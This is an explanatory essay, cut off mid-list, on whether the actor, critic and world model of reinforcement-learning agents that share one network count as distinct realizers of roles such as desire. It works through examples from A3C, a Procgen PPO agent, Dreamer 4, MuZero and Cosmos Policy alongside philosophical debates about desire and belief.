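# Shared network trunks and the individuation of actor, critic and world model

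## Actors, critics, world models and the network they share

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Engineers commonly give the agent several functions. An actor computes the policy, the probabilities with which the agent picks its actions. A critic computes a value estimate, a forecast of future reward that is used to correct the actor. Some agents also have a world model, which predicts what will happen next given the current situation and an action. In agents built on neural networks, these functions often share one large network that does nearly all the computing, and each function adds a few small layers of its own at the end.

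This sharing matters to the philosophy of mind because some theories tie desire to a particular job in a learning system. If an artificial agent had a desire, one might therefore hope to say which component it was in, but this assumes that the components are distinct enough to tell apart. Engineers call these systems "agents", which is little evidence that they have agency, but Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that artificial reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for a minimal form of it. On Butlin's account, those that use a model of their environment to search ahead can reasonably be said to act for reasons. Whether any of them has desires is a further question.

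### A game with five squares

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) uses a game small enough to work through by hand. Five squares stand in a column. The agent is on one of the three middle squares and moves up or down one square at each step. Reaching the top or bottom square ends the game. Entering the bottom square brings a reward of 1, and every other move brings 0.

Suppose the agent starts with a policy of choosing each move by a coin flip. The value of a square is the total reward the agent can expect from there on if it keeps to its policy, with later rewards counting for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward one step further off counts nine tenths as much. Under the coin-flip policy, the three middle squares, from top to bottom, have values of 0.170, 0.378 and 0.670. Under a policy of always moving down, their values are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Value therefore depends on both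 the situation and the policy, so a critic has to update its estimates as the actor changes.

Reward and value are easy to confuse. Moving from the middle square to the one below it brings no reward, but it leaves the agent better off. In *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, the philosopher Haas gives an everyday example. Drinking a cup of coffee may be rewarding in itself. Grinding the beans almost certainly is not, but it has expected value because it leads to the coffee.

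The advantage of an action is how much better it turns out than the policy led one to expect. An actor-critic agent can estimate it after a single move:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward just received, γ is the discount factor, V(s) is the critic's estimate for the square the agent left, and V(s′) is its estimate for the square the agent entered. If the coin-flipping agent moves down from the middle, δ is 0 + 0.9 × 0.670 − 0.378, or +0.225. If it moves up, δ is −0.225.

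δ then trains both the actor and the critic. The actor's update makes the chosen move more probable in that square if δ is positive, and less probable if δ is negative. The critic's update shifts V(s) a little towards r + γV(s′). Then the agent moves again and the loop repeats. At first all estimates are zero, so δ is zero and neither function changes until the agent happens to reach the bottom square, where δ is 1. That raises the estimate for the square just above. From then on, moving into that square from the middle also gives a positive δ, so positive estimates spread back up the column.

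An actor could learn without a critic, from whether each game ended in reward, but luck would sometimes reinforce its mistakes. For example, a coin-flipping agent on the lowest middle square may mistakenly move up and still win two moves later, so the final result would credit the bad move. With accurate estimates, the critic scores that move at 0.9 × 0.378 − 0.670, or −0.330, and the move becomes less likely. More generally, subtracting a learned value estimate from the observed return makes the actor's updates much less noisy, as Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016) explain in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

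None of this needs a world model. An agent that had one could take "middle square, move down" as input and output "lower square, no reward" without making the move. Murphy distinguishes two uses for such predictions. The agent can search through possible futures when choosing a move, or it can generate imaginary games to train its actor and critic on.

### Weights, trunks and heads

A table with one row per square is enough for five squares. In a video game, each situation is a screen full of pixels, and there are too many possible screens to list, so a neural network replaces the table.

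A neural network turns one list of numbers, the observation, into another through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed function. The results are the layer's activations. The network computes new activations for each observation, but its weights change only during training. Training uses a loss, a number that measures how bad the outputs are. The gradient of the loss shows, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly, and training moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient is calculated backwards from the output, so an error in the output leads to corrections in every layer that contributed to it.

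The trunk is the stack of layers whose output several functions use. A head is the small set of layers that turns the trunk's output into one function's output. Writing o for the observation, φ for the trunk, f for the policy head and v for the value head, the shared design is:

policy = f(φ(o))
value = v(φ(o))

There is one φ in both lines. In the separated design each function has a trunk of its own:

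policy = f(φ_A(o))
value = v(φ_C(o))

The notation follows Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*. They define the actor's weights as those of the trunk and the policy head, and the critic's weights as those of the trunk and the value head. The actor is therefore more than the policy head, which cannot turn pixels into a move without the trunk. A world model can be added in the same way, with a third head that takes the trunk's output and an action as input.

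An actor and critic that share a network are also trained together. Murphy writes a single loss for the whole network, a weighted sum of three terms: the squared error of the value estimate, a policy term that favours actions with positive advantage, and a bonus for keeping the policy somewhat random. Corrections from both heads add up in the trunk, so both jobs generally shape each trunk weight, in proportions that depend on the chosen weighting and the sizes of the errors.

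Engineers can control this flow with a stop-gradient, an instruction that lets a signal pass forward through the network but blocks the training correction from passing back. Murphy puts one around the advantage in the policy term. Without it, training could lower the policy term by inflating the critic's estimates, without improving play. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the missing stop-gradient as a common bug that makes the critic's baseline an unintended part of the actor's objective.

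With a stop-gradient in that position, the value error still reaches the trunk through the value head, and the policy error still reaches it through the policy head. To block one of these errors, an engineer puts a stop-gradient between the trunk and the corresponding head. That head still uses the trunk's activations but no longer helps shape them.

### From two elements to one network

The division between actor and critic is older than deep learning, and the two were easy to tell apart at first. Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983) built a learning system with two neuron-like elements that balanced a pole hinged to a cart by pushing the cart. The "associative search element", which would now be called the actor, learned which way to push. The only training information from outside was a failure signal, sent when the pole fell too far or the cart hit the end of its track. The "adaptive critic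 element", now called the critic, learned to turn that rare signal into a moment-to-moment evaluation.

In 2016, Mnih and colleagues introduced A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), in which many copies of an agent play in parallel and update a common set of weights. It beat the best earlier results on a standard set of Atari video games. Their equations use separate symbols for the weights of the policy and the value function, but they note that this is only for generality. In practice, they always shared some of the weights between the two, and typically shared every layer except the outputs.

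*Reinforcement Learning through Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic on a GPU* (2016), a paper on speeding up the method, describes a network with three shared layers. The first two are convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, and they have 16 and 32 filters. The third has 256 units. The network then splits into a policy output, which turns scores into probabilities, and a single number for the value. The value output is much smaller than the shared layers. A linear output on 256 units needs 256 weights and a constant, while the second convolutional layer alone has 8,192 weights, since each of its 32 filters covers 4 by 4 positions in 16 channels.

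Bista gives two good practical reasons to build agents this way. Sharing saves computation, because a single pass over the pixels serves both functions, and it can improve what the trunk learns. The position of a ball on the screen, for example, plausibly helps both in choosing a move and in forecasting the score. But the two losses can push the trunk's weights in different directions. Murphy still describes the single network with two heads as common, while noting the case that Garcin and colleagues make for separate networks.

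### Desire as a role

Philosophers distinguish a role from its realizer. A role is a job defined by its typical causes and effects, and a realizer is the part or state of a system that fills it. A doorstop's role, for example, is to keep a door from swinging shut, and a rubber wedge, a brick or a heavy bag of shopping can all realize it. The role doesn't determine which object fills it, so one has to look to find out.

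Some philosophers treat desire in this way. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) describes a procedure that starts from the causal role people already associate with desire, chiefly motivating intentional action, and then looks to psychology and neuroscience for what plays that role. Opinions differ on whether the desire is identical to what plays the role or numerically distinct from it. If the search finds no unified kind of thing, the concept drops out of scientific use.

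The reward theory of desire is the best-known product of this approach. Timothy Schroeder proposed it in 2004 and developed it with Nomy Arpaly in a 2014 book. On this theory, to desire something is to represent it in a way that makes it count as a reward for a learning system. A reward here is whatever triggers reinforcement learning, and it need not take effort or feel like a prize. Pober retells Arpaly and Schroeder's example of Juan, a novice dancer who matches his partner's step and sees a smile. If Juan's brain responds with a positive learning signal, then in some sense he desired that smile, probably as a token of approval. Juan can have the desire while asleep, because a standing desire is a lasting feature of how the system is organized, such that representing the smile would contribute to a learning signal. The theory covers only intrinsic desires, which are for things wanted for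 their own sake, so it excludes the wish to catch a bus in order to get somewhere.

Two sympathetic commentators propose accounts of desire that are closer to what a critic network computes. Pober identifies desire with the system's prediction that something will be rewarding, not with its response when the thing arrives. Haas counts either reward or expected value as enough for desire, so the bus ride and the grinding of the beans would also count as desired.

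The main rival is the action-based theory, according to which desiring something is being disposed to act to bring it about. Its standard counterexample is Warren Quinn's Radioman, who turns on every radio he comes across but gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. He has the disposition, but it seems odd to say he wants the radios on.

Each theory picks out a job, and in an actor-critic agent each job seems to belong to one component. The actor produces behaviour, while the learning signal δ depends on the reward and the critic's estimates. In the 1983 pole-balancer, one could point to a separate element for each. In A3C, the critic is the trunk plus 257 numbers, and the actor is the same trunk plus a small head. It is therefore unclear whether one component can realize a desire when almost all of it is also part of the other components.

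## Settling what "distinct" requires

That doubt becomes an argument once one spells out its steps:

1. Two roles have distinct realizers only if distinct parts of the agent fill them.
2. In an agent with a shared trunk, the same part does nearly all the work of choosing actions, estimating value and predicting what happens next.
3. So the actor, the critic and the world model are not distinct parts.
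4. So their roles do not have distinct realizers.

Call this the argument from sharing. If it succeeds, asking which component a desire is in would be like asking which side of a coin pays the bus fare. The second premise is roughly true of agents like A3C, so most of the dispute is over "distinct", which has at least four readings:

- Non-identical: the actor and the critic are not one and the same thing, because one has some part or property that the other lacks.
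- Disjoint: they have no part in common.
- Separately modifiable: an engineer can change either one while the other stays as it was.
- Functionally discrete: on a given occasion, it can be a fact that one of them acted and the other did not.

Disjoint things, which have no parts in common, are always non-identical, but disjointness guarantees little else. For example, the two pedals of a bicycle are disjoint, yet a rider cannot turn one without turning the other.

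### Two committees with eight members in common

Suppose a charity has a finance committee and a buildings committee, with nine members each. Eight people sit on both. The ninth member of the finance committee is an accountant, and the ninth member of the buildings committee is an architect.

If "distinct" means non-identical, the charity has two committees, since the accountant belongs to only one of them. The actor, the critic and any world model are also distinct, because each has its own head. On this reading step 3 does not follow from step 2, because the shared trunk does nearly all the work but not all of it.

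Complete overlap is a harder case. Gabriel Uzquiano imagined the US Senate appointing every Supreme Court Justice to a special committee. If "the Supreme Court" is just a name for its current members, the court and the committee would seem to be the same thing, although they presumably have different powers. Uzquiano holds that members compose a group but are not identical to it. *The Chief Supreme Court Justice* (2007) replies that the same reasoning would produce a puzzle about an office with one holder, where few people would want to add a second entity alongside the judge.

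Identical membership is also a problem for simple accounts of what groups believe. On one such account, a group believes whatever most of its members believe, provided this is common knowledge among them. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert argues that this is too weak. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* illustrates the point with a company that happens to put the same people on two committees, one of which has to develop an office dress code. On the simple account, both committees would have the same beliefs, regardless of their jobs.

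Some artificial agents that have no policy head raise roughly the same question as the court. They estimate the value of every available action and take the one with the highest estimate, so the same weights and outputs serve as both actor and critic, and it is unclear whether that makes one component or two. An agent with a shared trunk and separate heads doesn't raise this question, because each component has its own head.

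If "distinct" means disjoint, step 3 follows, but the first premise then implies that the realizers of different roles can never share a part. By that standard, the charity doesn't have two distinct committees. Nothing in the idea of a role rules out sharing, and the same smaller part can belong to several realizers. One could avoid the overlap by calling the policy head alone the actor and the value head alone the critic. But neither head can do its job without the trunk, so each is only part of what fills its role, just as the accountant is only part of the finance committee.

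Drawing the trunk as one box may also exaggerate the overlap, because a network that several functions share can contain parts that only some of them use. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) traced which neurons language models use in 46 tasks covering language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. Tasks that draw on the same network in the human brain used overlapping neurons in the models, while tasks that draw on different brain networks used distinct ones. The study did not cover actor-critic agents, though, and choosing a move and valuing a position in the same game may well have more in common than grammar and physics do.

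Separate modifiability is harder to assess because it depends on the change. Replacing the accountant leaves the buildings committee as it was, while replacing one of the eight shared members changes both committees. But a change to the shared members may affect only one committee's decisions. If all eight took a course in bookkeeping, they might vote differently on budgets but not on roofs.

The same is true of a network. An engineer can alter the policy head without changing the value estimate. A change to the trunk can also affect one output without the other, even when both heads use all of the trunk's final units. Suppose a trunk ends in two units, with activations a and b. The policy head computes a + b as its score for moving down, and the value head computes a − b as its estimate. Adding 1 to both activations raises only the policy score, by 2, while adding 1 to a and subtracting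 1 from b raises only the value estimate, also by 2.

So functions that share all their units can still be separately modifiable, and step 3 doesn't follow on this reading either. Separate modification is much harder in a real trunk, because a change to its weights affects the activations for many observations at once. Experiments are needed to find out whether the effects can be confined to one function. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) similarly considers whether changing one of a language model's beliefs wrongly changes unrelated ones.

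Functional discreteness is about particular occasions. If the eight shared members and the accountant meet on Tuesday and approve money for a new roof, the minutes show that the finance committee acted and the buildings committee did not. If the eight talk it over at lunch and someone phones a roofer, there may be no fact about which committee decided. The people are nearly the same in both cases, but on Tuesday they followed a procedure that belonged to the finance committee.

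An agent like A3C has something comparable. After training, it draws its moves from the policy output, so an engineer could delete the value head without changing how the agent plays. The value output contributes to the learning signal, δ, during training but plays no part in choosing a move. But if the critic is the trunk plus the value head, then most of the critic helped produce that move. Whether the critic "acted" depends on whether one means its output or the activity that produces it. An older debate about belief concerns much the same problem.

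### A network that stores sixteen propositions

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that if a certain kind of neural network is the right model of human memory, then beliefs don't exist. They didn't claim that the model is right.

The argument starts from how people ordinarily explain one another's actions. Alice wants to send some emails and to talk to her research assistant. She believes she can do either at her office, and she goes there. Either desire could have caused the trip, but people assume that there is a fact about which one did. Her desire to talk to the assistant may have caused it, while her desire to send emails played no part.

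Beliefs work the same way in their other example. The butler says he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Inspector Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and concludes that the butler is lying. He may have drawn this conclusion from the belief about the hotel, the belief about the train, or both. People also think that someone can lose a single belief. Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator.

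Ramsey and colleagues use the term propositional modularity for the assumptions that beliefs and desires are functionally discrete, have meanings, and cause behaviour and other mental states. Many older models of memory fit these assumptions well. In a semantic network, for example, each remembered proposition has its own labelled node with links to the relevant concepts. A modeller can delete one node and leave the rest unchanged, or check which nodes became active during a search.

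Their own model, Network A, had 16 input units, 4 hidden units and 1 output unit. They trained it to judge whether 16 propositions were true or false. Each proposition was coded as a string of 16 0s and 1s, with eight digits for the animal and eight for the property, so "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111. Ten of the propositions were true and six, such as "Fish have legs", were false. Training stopped when the output was consistently above 0.9 for the true ones and below 0.1 for the false ones. The network also gave the right answers for two propositions outside the training set, "Cats have legs" (true) and "Cats have scales" (false).

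If every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, as is usual in such networks, Network A has 68 connection weights. Each hidden and output unit also has a bias, an adjustable constant, which makes 73 numbers in all. The network computes every answer from these same 73 numbers, and no particular group of them stores "Dogs have fur".

Ramsey and colleagues trained a second network on the same propositions as the first, plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, but none of the differences could be identified as the new belief. Both networks store the information that dogs have fur, but they share no feature, describable in terms of units and weights, that would explain why.

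The philosopher Frances Egan set out the argument in four steps in Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*. Slightly simplified, they are:

1. The network has no discrete, identifiable substructures that stand for individual propositions.
2. So one cannot plausibly say that the representation of a particular proposition played a causal role in what the network did.
3. The ordinary conception of belief implies that particular beliefs do play causal roles on particular occasions.
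4. So if the best models of human thinking are networks of this sort, the ordinary conception is false.

Concluding from this that beliefs don't exist takes a further step, since a theory can be wrong about things that do exist, as Ptolemy's was badly wrong about the planets. Ramsey and colleagues think beliefs would be more like phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off, because nothing in the network resembles a belief closely enough. They admit this is a judgment call.

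They also limit the argument to networks that spread information across many units and whose hidden units have no straightforward meaning individually. The network must also model thinking itself, not the machinery that thinking runs on. Otherwise, beliefs and the network could both be real, just as a computer can have both files and transistors.

Ramsey and colleagues also object to identifying beliefs with the network's activation patterns. "Dogs have fur" produces its own pattern on the four hidden units (21, 75, 73 and 12), but they point out that the pattern exists only as long as the input does, while a belief can last for years. They also object to identifying the belief with the network's disposition to produce the pattern. The disposition does last, but all of Network A's dispositions depend on the same weights, and they see no way to say that one disposition was at work in an answer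 and another was not.

### Replies on behalf of belief

In *Radical Ascent* (1991), a response to this argument, Andy Clark agreed that it must be possible to say which beliefs caused an action, but denied that this takes a separate inner state for each belief. He used a counterfactual test, on which a belief caused an action if the agent wouldn't have performed the action without it. Someone who sees a car crash and phones for help wouldn't have phoned without believing that there had been a crash, but would have phoned without believing that cats have fur. The test therefore identifies which of the two beliefs caused the call, however the brain stores them.

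Stich, in *Do True Believers Exist?*, replied with the case of Clouseau. Suppose Clouseau's belief about the train led him to his conclusion and his belief about the hotel played no role. Without the belief about the train, he might well have remembered the hotel and reached the same conclusion. The test then gives the wrong result, because the belief that led to the conclusion was not necessary for it. Stich thinks such cases are common, since people often have several sufficient grounds for a conclusion.

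This does defeat the simple test, but the test fails equally for a semantic network, or for two stones flying at a window, where the second would have broken the glass if the first had missed. In those cases, one can still find out which node became active or which stone arrived first. On Ramsey and colleagues' view, there is nothing comparable to find out in Network A. Clark therefore still needs to explain what makes it true that one belief acted and the other didn't.

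A more radical option is to stop looking for an inner part that has the desires. Clark argues in *Dealing in Futures* that people who ascribe beliefs are commenting on someone's overall skills and knowledge, and that the facts that make them right need not be about any particular sub-system. On a similar view of desire, the whole agent would have the desires, and there would be no reason to choose between its components.

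Egan objects that the move from step 1 to step 2 works only if a representation has to be a discrete substructure to cause anything, and that Ramsey and colleagues give no argument for that. Something can be discrete at one level of description even if the structure that realizes it is not discrete at a lower level. Egan's example is the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which has a definite role in genetics even if the chemical structure that realizes it has no discrete role in biochemistry. The example is not ideal, because the sickle-cell mutation changes a single letter of DNA and so is discrete at the chemical level too. The committees are a better example. The finance committee's vote caused the charity to pay for a roof, although eight of the nine people who voted also make up most of another committee.

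Egan also qualifies the story about Henry. Someone who forgets that he has unplugged the phone also forgets that he has unplugged something, and that nobody can currently reach him by phone. People therefore seldom gain or lose exactly one belief. If we can't expect ordinary beliefs to be perfectly separately modifiable, it would be odd to demand this of an actor and a critic.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* reports that Dennett and Heil also thought Ramsey and colleagues had read more discrete structure into the ordinary conception of belief than it contains. Ramsey moved the other way, arguing in 2007 that networks of this sort have no inner representations at all. If he is right, a critic's hidden units would not represent value, but its output would still serve as an estimate in training.

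In *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology* (1994), Forster and Saidel take the argument to depend on the idea that activating the nodes and connections that encode one representation also activates every other representation they encode. As a counterexample, they built a very simple network that, as Egan describes it, spreads each representation over many places but still lets someone add or delete a single representation.

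One might naturally suspect that nothing in such a network is really both spread out and acting separately. In the example with two units, this would mean that the sum and the difference of the activations were the real parts all along and never overlapped. That may be a reasonable way to count parts, but it implies that two states can use exactly the same units and still be separable. Shared units therefore don't show that the states are inseparable, and there is little other evidence for the argument from sharing.

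### Many beliefs in one store, several roles in one network

Even if Ramsey and colleagues are right about belief, their conclusion doesn't carry over directly to an actor and a critic. Network A's sixteen propositions differ in content, but the network holds them in one store, does the same job with all of them, and gives all its answers through the same output unit. An actor and a critic do different jobs and have separate outputs. The policy output goes to the step that draws a move, and the value output goes into δ. An engineer can find out whether the value estimate contributed to a choice by reading the program to see where that number went.

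This also helps with the kind of case in which Clark's test failed. For example, an agent on the middle square of the five-square game has a policy that strongly favours moving down, and a world model that it uses to search ahead only when the policy is unsure. The agent moves down. Without the strong preference, it would have searched and chosen the same move, so the counterfactual test wrongly implies that the policy did not cause the move. But on that occasion the program took the policy's move and never ran the search, and this is true even if the policy and the search use the same trunk.

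There is also less reason to demand discreteness of a critic than of a belief. Ramsey and colleagues could appeal to what people ordinarily assume about beliefs, but "critic" is an engineers' term, and people have no ordinary assumptions about how a critic must be built. If a critic has to be functionally discrete, it must be because of what someone wants to use it to explain.

The analogy holds inside the trunk. Nothing in the wiring marks a trunk weight as the actor's or the critic's, just as no weight in Network A belongs to "Dogs have fur". The analogy also holds between the contents of a single component. Suppose a game rewards the agent for collecting coins and keys. The critic combines the prospects of both into one number, so asking whether the agent learned to turn left because of the coin or the key raises the same problem as Alice's case. Separating the actor from the critic would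 not help with this problem, even if the two ran on different computers.

### How much distinctness an explanation needs

How distinct the components have to be depends on what one wants to explain with them, so none of the four readings is right for every purpose.

In the five-square game, a mistaken move became less likely because its δ was negative. This explanation requires only that the policy and the value estimate are different quantities and that the value estimate helps to correct the policy. It holds whether or not the same layers computed both.

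An engineer who wants to know whether an agent could come to value something new and keep its existing skills is asking about separate modifiability. The answer depends on how the trunk responds to changes, which can't be determined from the architecture diagram. The claim that an agent moved down on one occasion because it forecast a reward, and not out of trained habit, requires functional discreteness. Checking that claim involves finding out which outputs the agent used on that move and what produced them.

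Only a few explanations need the components to be disjoint. Deleting the critic after training to save memory frees a whole network if the actor and critic are separate, but only the value head if they share a trunk. A guarantee that damage to the critic can't affect the actor would also require disjoint parts. The argument from sharing is sound against anyone who needs disjoint components, but for anyone else, the question of whether the components are distinct stays open until someone examines the particular agent. A philosopher who wants to place a desire in the critic therefore has to say first what that desire would explain.

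## Mapping what an agent's components share

Examining a particular agent starts with tracing its connections. Architecture diagrams usually have one kind of arrow, but the parts of a network can be connected in at least three ways, so a useful map has three kinds of line:

- Weight lines run from a set of weights to every output they help to compute.
- Influence lines run from one activation to another if a change in the first could change the second.
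- Training lines run from a loss to every weight that its gradient adjusts.

Knowing that two components share weights doesn't tell you how they affect each other. Suppose two bakers work in separate kitchens from the same recipe book, where the recipes correspond to the weights. Neither touches the other's dough, so no influence line runs between their loaves. If only one of them writes corrections in the book, only that baker's failures change the bread, and they change it in both kitchens.

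In a neural network, training lines normally run backward along the influence lines. A stop-gradient removes a training line but leaves the influence line in place. Engineers can also freeze part of the network, which means they don't update its weights while the other parts still use its activations.

The map shows which components a change could affect, but not how much it would affect them. For example, a head may give almost no weight to half the activations it receives, and measurement is needed to find that out.

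### A PPO agent for sixteen games

Procgen is a set of 16 video games in which a program generates the levels, so an agent can face a new level every time it plays. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* to help find out whether agents learn general skills or essentially memorize particular levels. In every game, the agent receives a 64-by-64-pixel colour image and picks one of 15 actions.

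By default, Cobbe and colleagues train their agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an actor-critic method that limits how far each update can move the policy. They take their network's convolutional layers from IMPALA, an earlier agent. This combination was still in use in August 2026, when *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* reported Procgen experiments with PPO and an IMPALA-style trunk ending in 256 units. *Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues, 2025) gives the layer sizes for the standard small version, in which the actor and critic share the trunk, so one can count its weights by hand.

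The trunk has three blocks of five convolutional layers each, with 16 filters per layer in the first block and 32 in the other two. Each filter covers 3 by 3 positions in every incoming channel. The input image has three channels (red, green and blue), so the first layer has 16 × 3 × 3 × 3 weights and 16 biases, or 448 parameters. Each of the other four layers in the first block has 16 × 16 × 3 × 3 weights and 16 biases, or 2,320 parameters, which brings the block's total to 9,728. The same arithmetic gives 41,632 for the second block and 46,240 for the third.

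Each block also halves the picture's height and width, which leaves 8 by 8 positions with 32 channels, or 2,048 numbers. The trunk's last layer connects all of these to 256 units, which takes 2,048 × 256 weights and 256 biases, or 524,544. The policy head then needs 256 weights and a bias for each of the 15 actions, and the value head needs 257 numbers, as in A3C. Counting biases as weights, the weight lines and training lines look like this:

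| Part | Weights | Outputs it helps to compute | Errors that train it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trunk | 622,144 | Policy and value | Policy and value |
| Policy head | 3,855 | Policy | Policy |
| Value head | 257 | Value | Value |

The total of 626,256 weights matches the figure that Trumpp and colleagues report, and the trunk contains 99.3% of them. The critic shares all but 257 of its 622,401 weights with the actor.

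Weight counts are a crude measure of sharing, though. A convolutional layer applies the same few weights at many positions, so it accounts for a far larger share of the computation than of the weights. One pass through this network takes roughly 30.6 million multiplications, and only 4,096 of them are in the two heads. The actor and critic therefore share about 99.99% of the multiplications.

However, many of the shared weights may do very little. The trunk's last layer holds 83.76% of the network's weights. In a weight-removal experiment, Trumpp and colleagues accidentally cut only this layer, to a tiny fraction of its size, and the agent still performed well. They then found that a large proportion of the layer's units had outputs close to zero. Their redesigned trunk averages each channel over the whole picture before the last layer. In a version with twice as many filters, this change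 shrinks the network from 1,441,680 weights to 409,488 and improves play on new levels. The trunk still holds 99.0% of the weights, down from 99.7%, because the heads are so small.

The influence lines run from the picture through the trunk to the 256 units, and from there to each head. No line connects the heads, so the value estimate can affect the agent's moves only through training. Both errors train the trunk, and *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* multiplies the value error by 0.5 before adding it in.

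In this agent, all three kinds of line mark off the two heads, and none divides the trunk. Engineers can change where the lines fall by giving each function its own trunk, as Garcin and colleagues advocate, or by training the policy and the value function in separate phases, as in *Phasic Policy Gradient*.

### Dreamer 4, an agent inside a world model

The Procgen agent has no world model, but Dreamer 4, presented in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), consists almost entirely of one. It learned to play Minecraft, a game of digging for materials and crafting tools, from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without interacting with the real game during training. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds this way, though in only 0.7% of hour-long episodes. Experienced human players need about 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions to find a diamond.

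Dreamer 4 is built on a transformer, a network that processes a sequence of tokens, each a list of numbers. In each layer, a step called attention passes information between tokens, and a mask determines which tokens can receive information from which others. The layer then updates every token with the same weights. A network with 400 million weights first compresses each video frame into tokens. The main transformer, which has 1.6 billion weights, then predicts the next frame's tokens from earlier frames and actions.

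Training has three phases. In the first, the transformer learns to predict video. In the second, Hafner and colleagues add "agent tokens" to the sequence, which indicate which of 20 tasks the agent should work on. A policy head takes these tokens as input and learns to predict the human player's actions, and a reward head learns to predict the task's reward. In the third phase, they add a value head. The transformer generates imaginary play, and the policy improves by trial and error inside it.

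The agent tokens can read from every other token, but no other token can read from them. Hafner and colleagues designed the mask this way to keep the world model from mistaking the task for a direct cause of what happens in the video. In the recordings, players whose task is to find a diamond are presumably more likely to find one. A world model with access to the task might therefore learn to predict diamonds whenever the task is to find them, whatever the player does. A policy trained in that world model could then get imagined rewards for useless actions. With the mask, the task can affect the predicted video only through the policy's actions.

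This puts a clear boundary inside a network whose functions share nearly all their weights. Without the agent tokens and the three heads that read them, the transformer would still predict the same video for any given sequence of actions. Deleting the world model, however, would also remove the actor and critic, which depend on most of it.

Despite the mask, the second phase of training still changes the world model's weights. The agent tokens read from the video tokens, so the gradients of the policy and reward errors flow back through those connections and adjust the whole transformer. Hafner and colleagues keep the video prediction loss during this phase to preserve what the transformer has already learned.

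In the third phase, training updates only the policy and value heads and keeps the transformer frozen. Errors in the value estimates therefore never change the transformer, although the critic can't produce an estimate without it. According to a footnote in the paper, training the whole transformer in this phase brings small additional benefits but takes more computing. The losses for video prediction, rewards and the earlier policy would then have to keep applying to preserve those functions. So the network can be trained without freezing the transformer, but freezing it takes less computing and improves the policy and value estimates without damaging the other functions.

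### MuZero and a model without its own picture of the world

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, a program that plans ahead in a world it has learned to predict. It matched the superhuman play of its predecessor AlphaZero in the three board games and also learned 57 Atari games. MuZero has three functions:

s = h(o)
r, s′ = g(s, a)
p, v = f(s)

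MuZero's representation function h turns the observation o into a hidden state s, a list of numbers that stands for the current situation. The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and an action a, and predicts the reward r and the next hidden state s′. The prediction function f turns a hidden state into a policy p and a value estimate v. To look two moves ahead, MuZero applies h once, g twice and f to the result. It never has to generate a picture of the board or screen.

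*MiniZero* (2023) describes MuZero's three functions as separate networks. The world model has its own weights, in g, so by weights alone MuZero is less fused than Dreamer 4. The policy and value estimate share the two-headed network f. Training ties MuZero's functions together more closely than shared weights do.

In training, MuZero takes a recorded stretch of play, applies h to the first observation, and then applies g once for each of the next five actions. This gives six hidden states and five predicted rewards, one from each application of g. From each hidden state, f predicts a policy and a value. The program compares the rewards and values with what happened in the game, and the policies with the moves its search favoured. It then adjusts all three networks together to reduce the combined error.

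A value error at the last step propagates back through f, then g five times, then h. Errors in 15 of the 17 predictions update g (five rewards, five values and five policies). The other two predictions are the policy and value for the first hidden state, which don't depend on g. Reward errors don't update f, because f isn't used to predict rewards. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) identifies this approach to learning the model as the key difference between MuZero and many earlier agents with world models.

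None of these errors measures how far a prediction is from the next screen or board position. *Combining Off and On-Policy Training in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that the hidden state only has to support accurate predictions of the quantities used in planning. If clouds drift across the background of a game without affecting play, training does not penalize g for ignoring them.

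Training on the actor's and critic's errors also provides much of what makes g a useful model. Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that a model could predict its own next hidden state perfectly by representing every situation with the same numbers, but it would then be useless for making decisions. MuZero's training penalizes this, because f could not give a winning position and a losing one different values if they had the same hidden state. In a game with no reward until the end, nearly everything g learns has to come from the policy and value errors.

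The influence lines depend on how MuZero picks its move. Normally, it searches through many possible sequences of moves, using p to decide which are worth exploring and v to evaluate the states they lead to. If the actor is whatever computes the policy, it includes the critic and the world model during a search, since the final choice depends on all of them. But MuZero can also choose directly from p without searching, and the 2019 paper reports that it still performed well across the Atari games. In that case, g is not used, and the actor is just h and part of f.

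### Cosmos Policy, a network without heads

*Cosmos Policy* (January 2026), by researchers at NVIDIA and Stanford University, describes a robot controller that has no separate heads for actions or values. The researchers started with a video model of two billion weights, which generates a plausible continuation of a given picture by starting from random noise and removing it over several steps. They then trained the model further on sequences in which some frames aren't pictures.

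For a robot with three cameras, the sequence has 11 frames. The first is blank, and the next four hold the robot's current joint positions and the three current camera views. The sixth holds a series of upcoming actions. The next four hold the future joint positions and the three future camera views, and the last holds the value of the future state.

A value is one number, so the researchers rescale it and copy it into every position of its frame. To read the model's estimate, they average over the frame and undo the rescaling. They treat actions in much the same way. The same layers therefore produce the future camera views, the robot's actions and the value estimates.

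What the network does depends on which frames it receives and which it has to generate:

- As a policy, it receives the current situation and generates the actions, the future state and its value.
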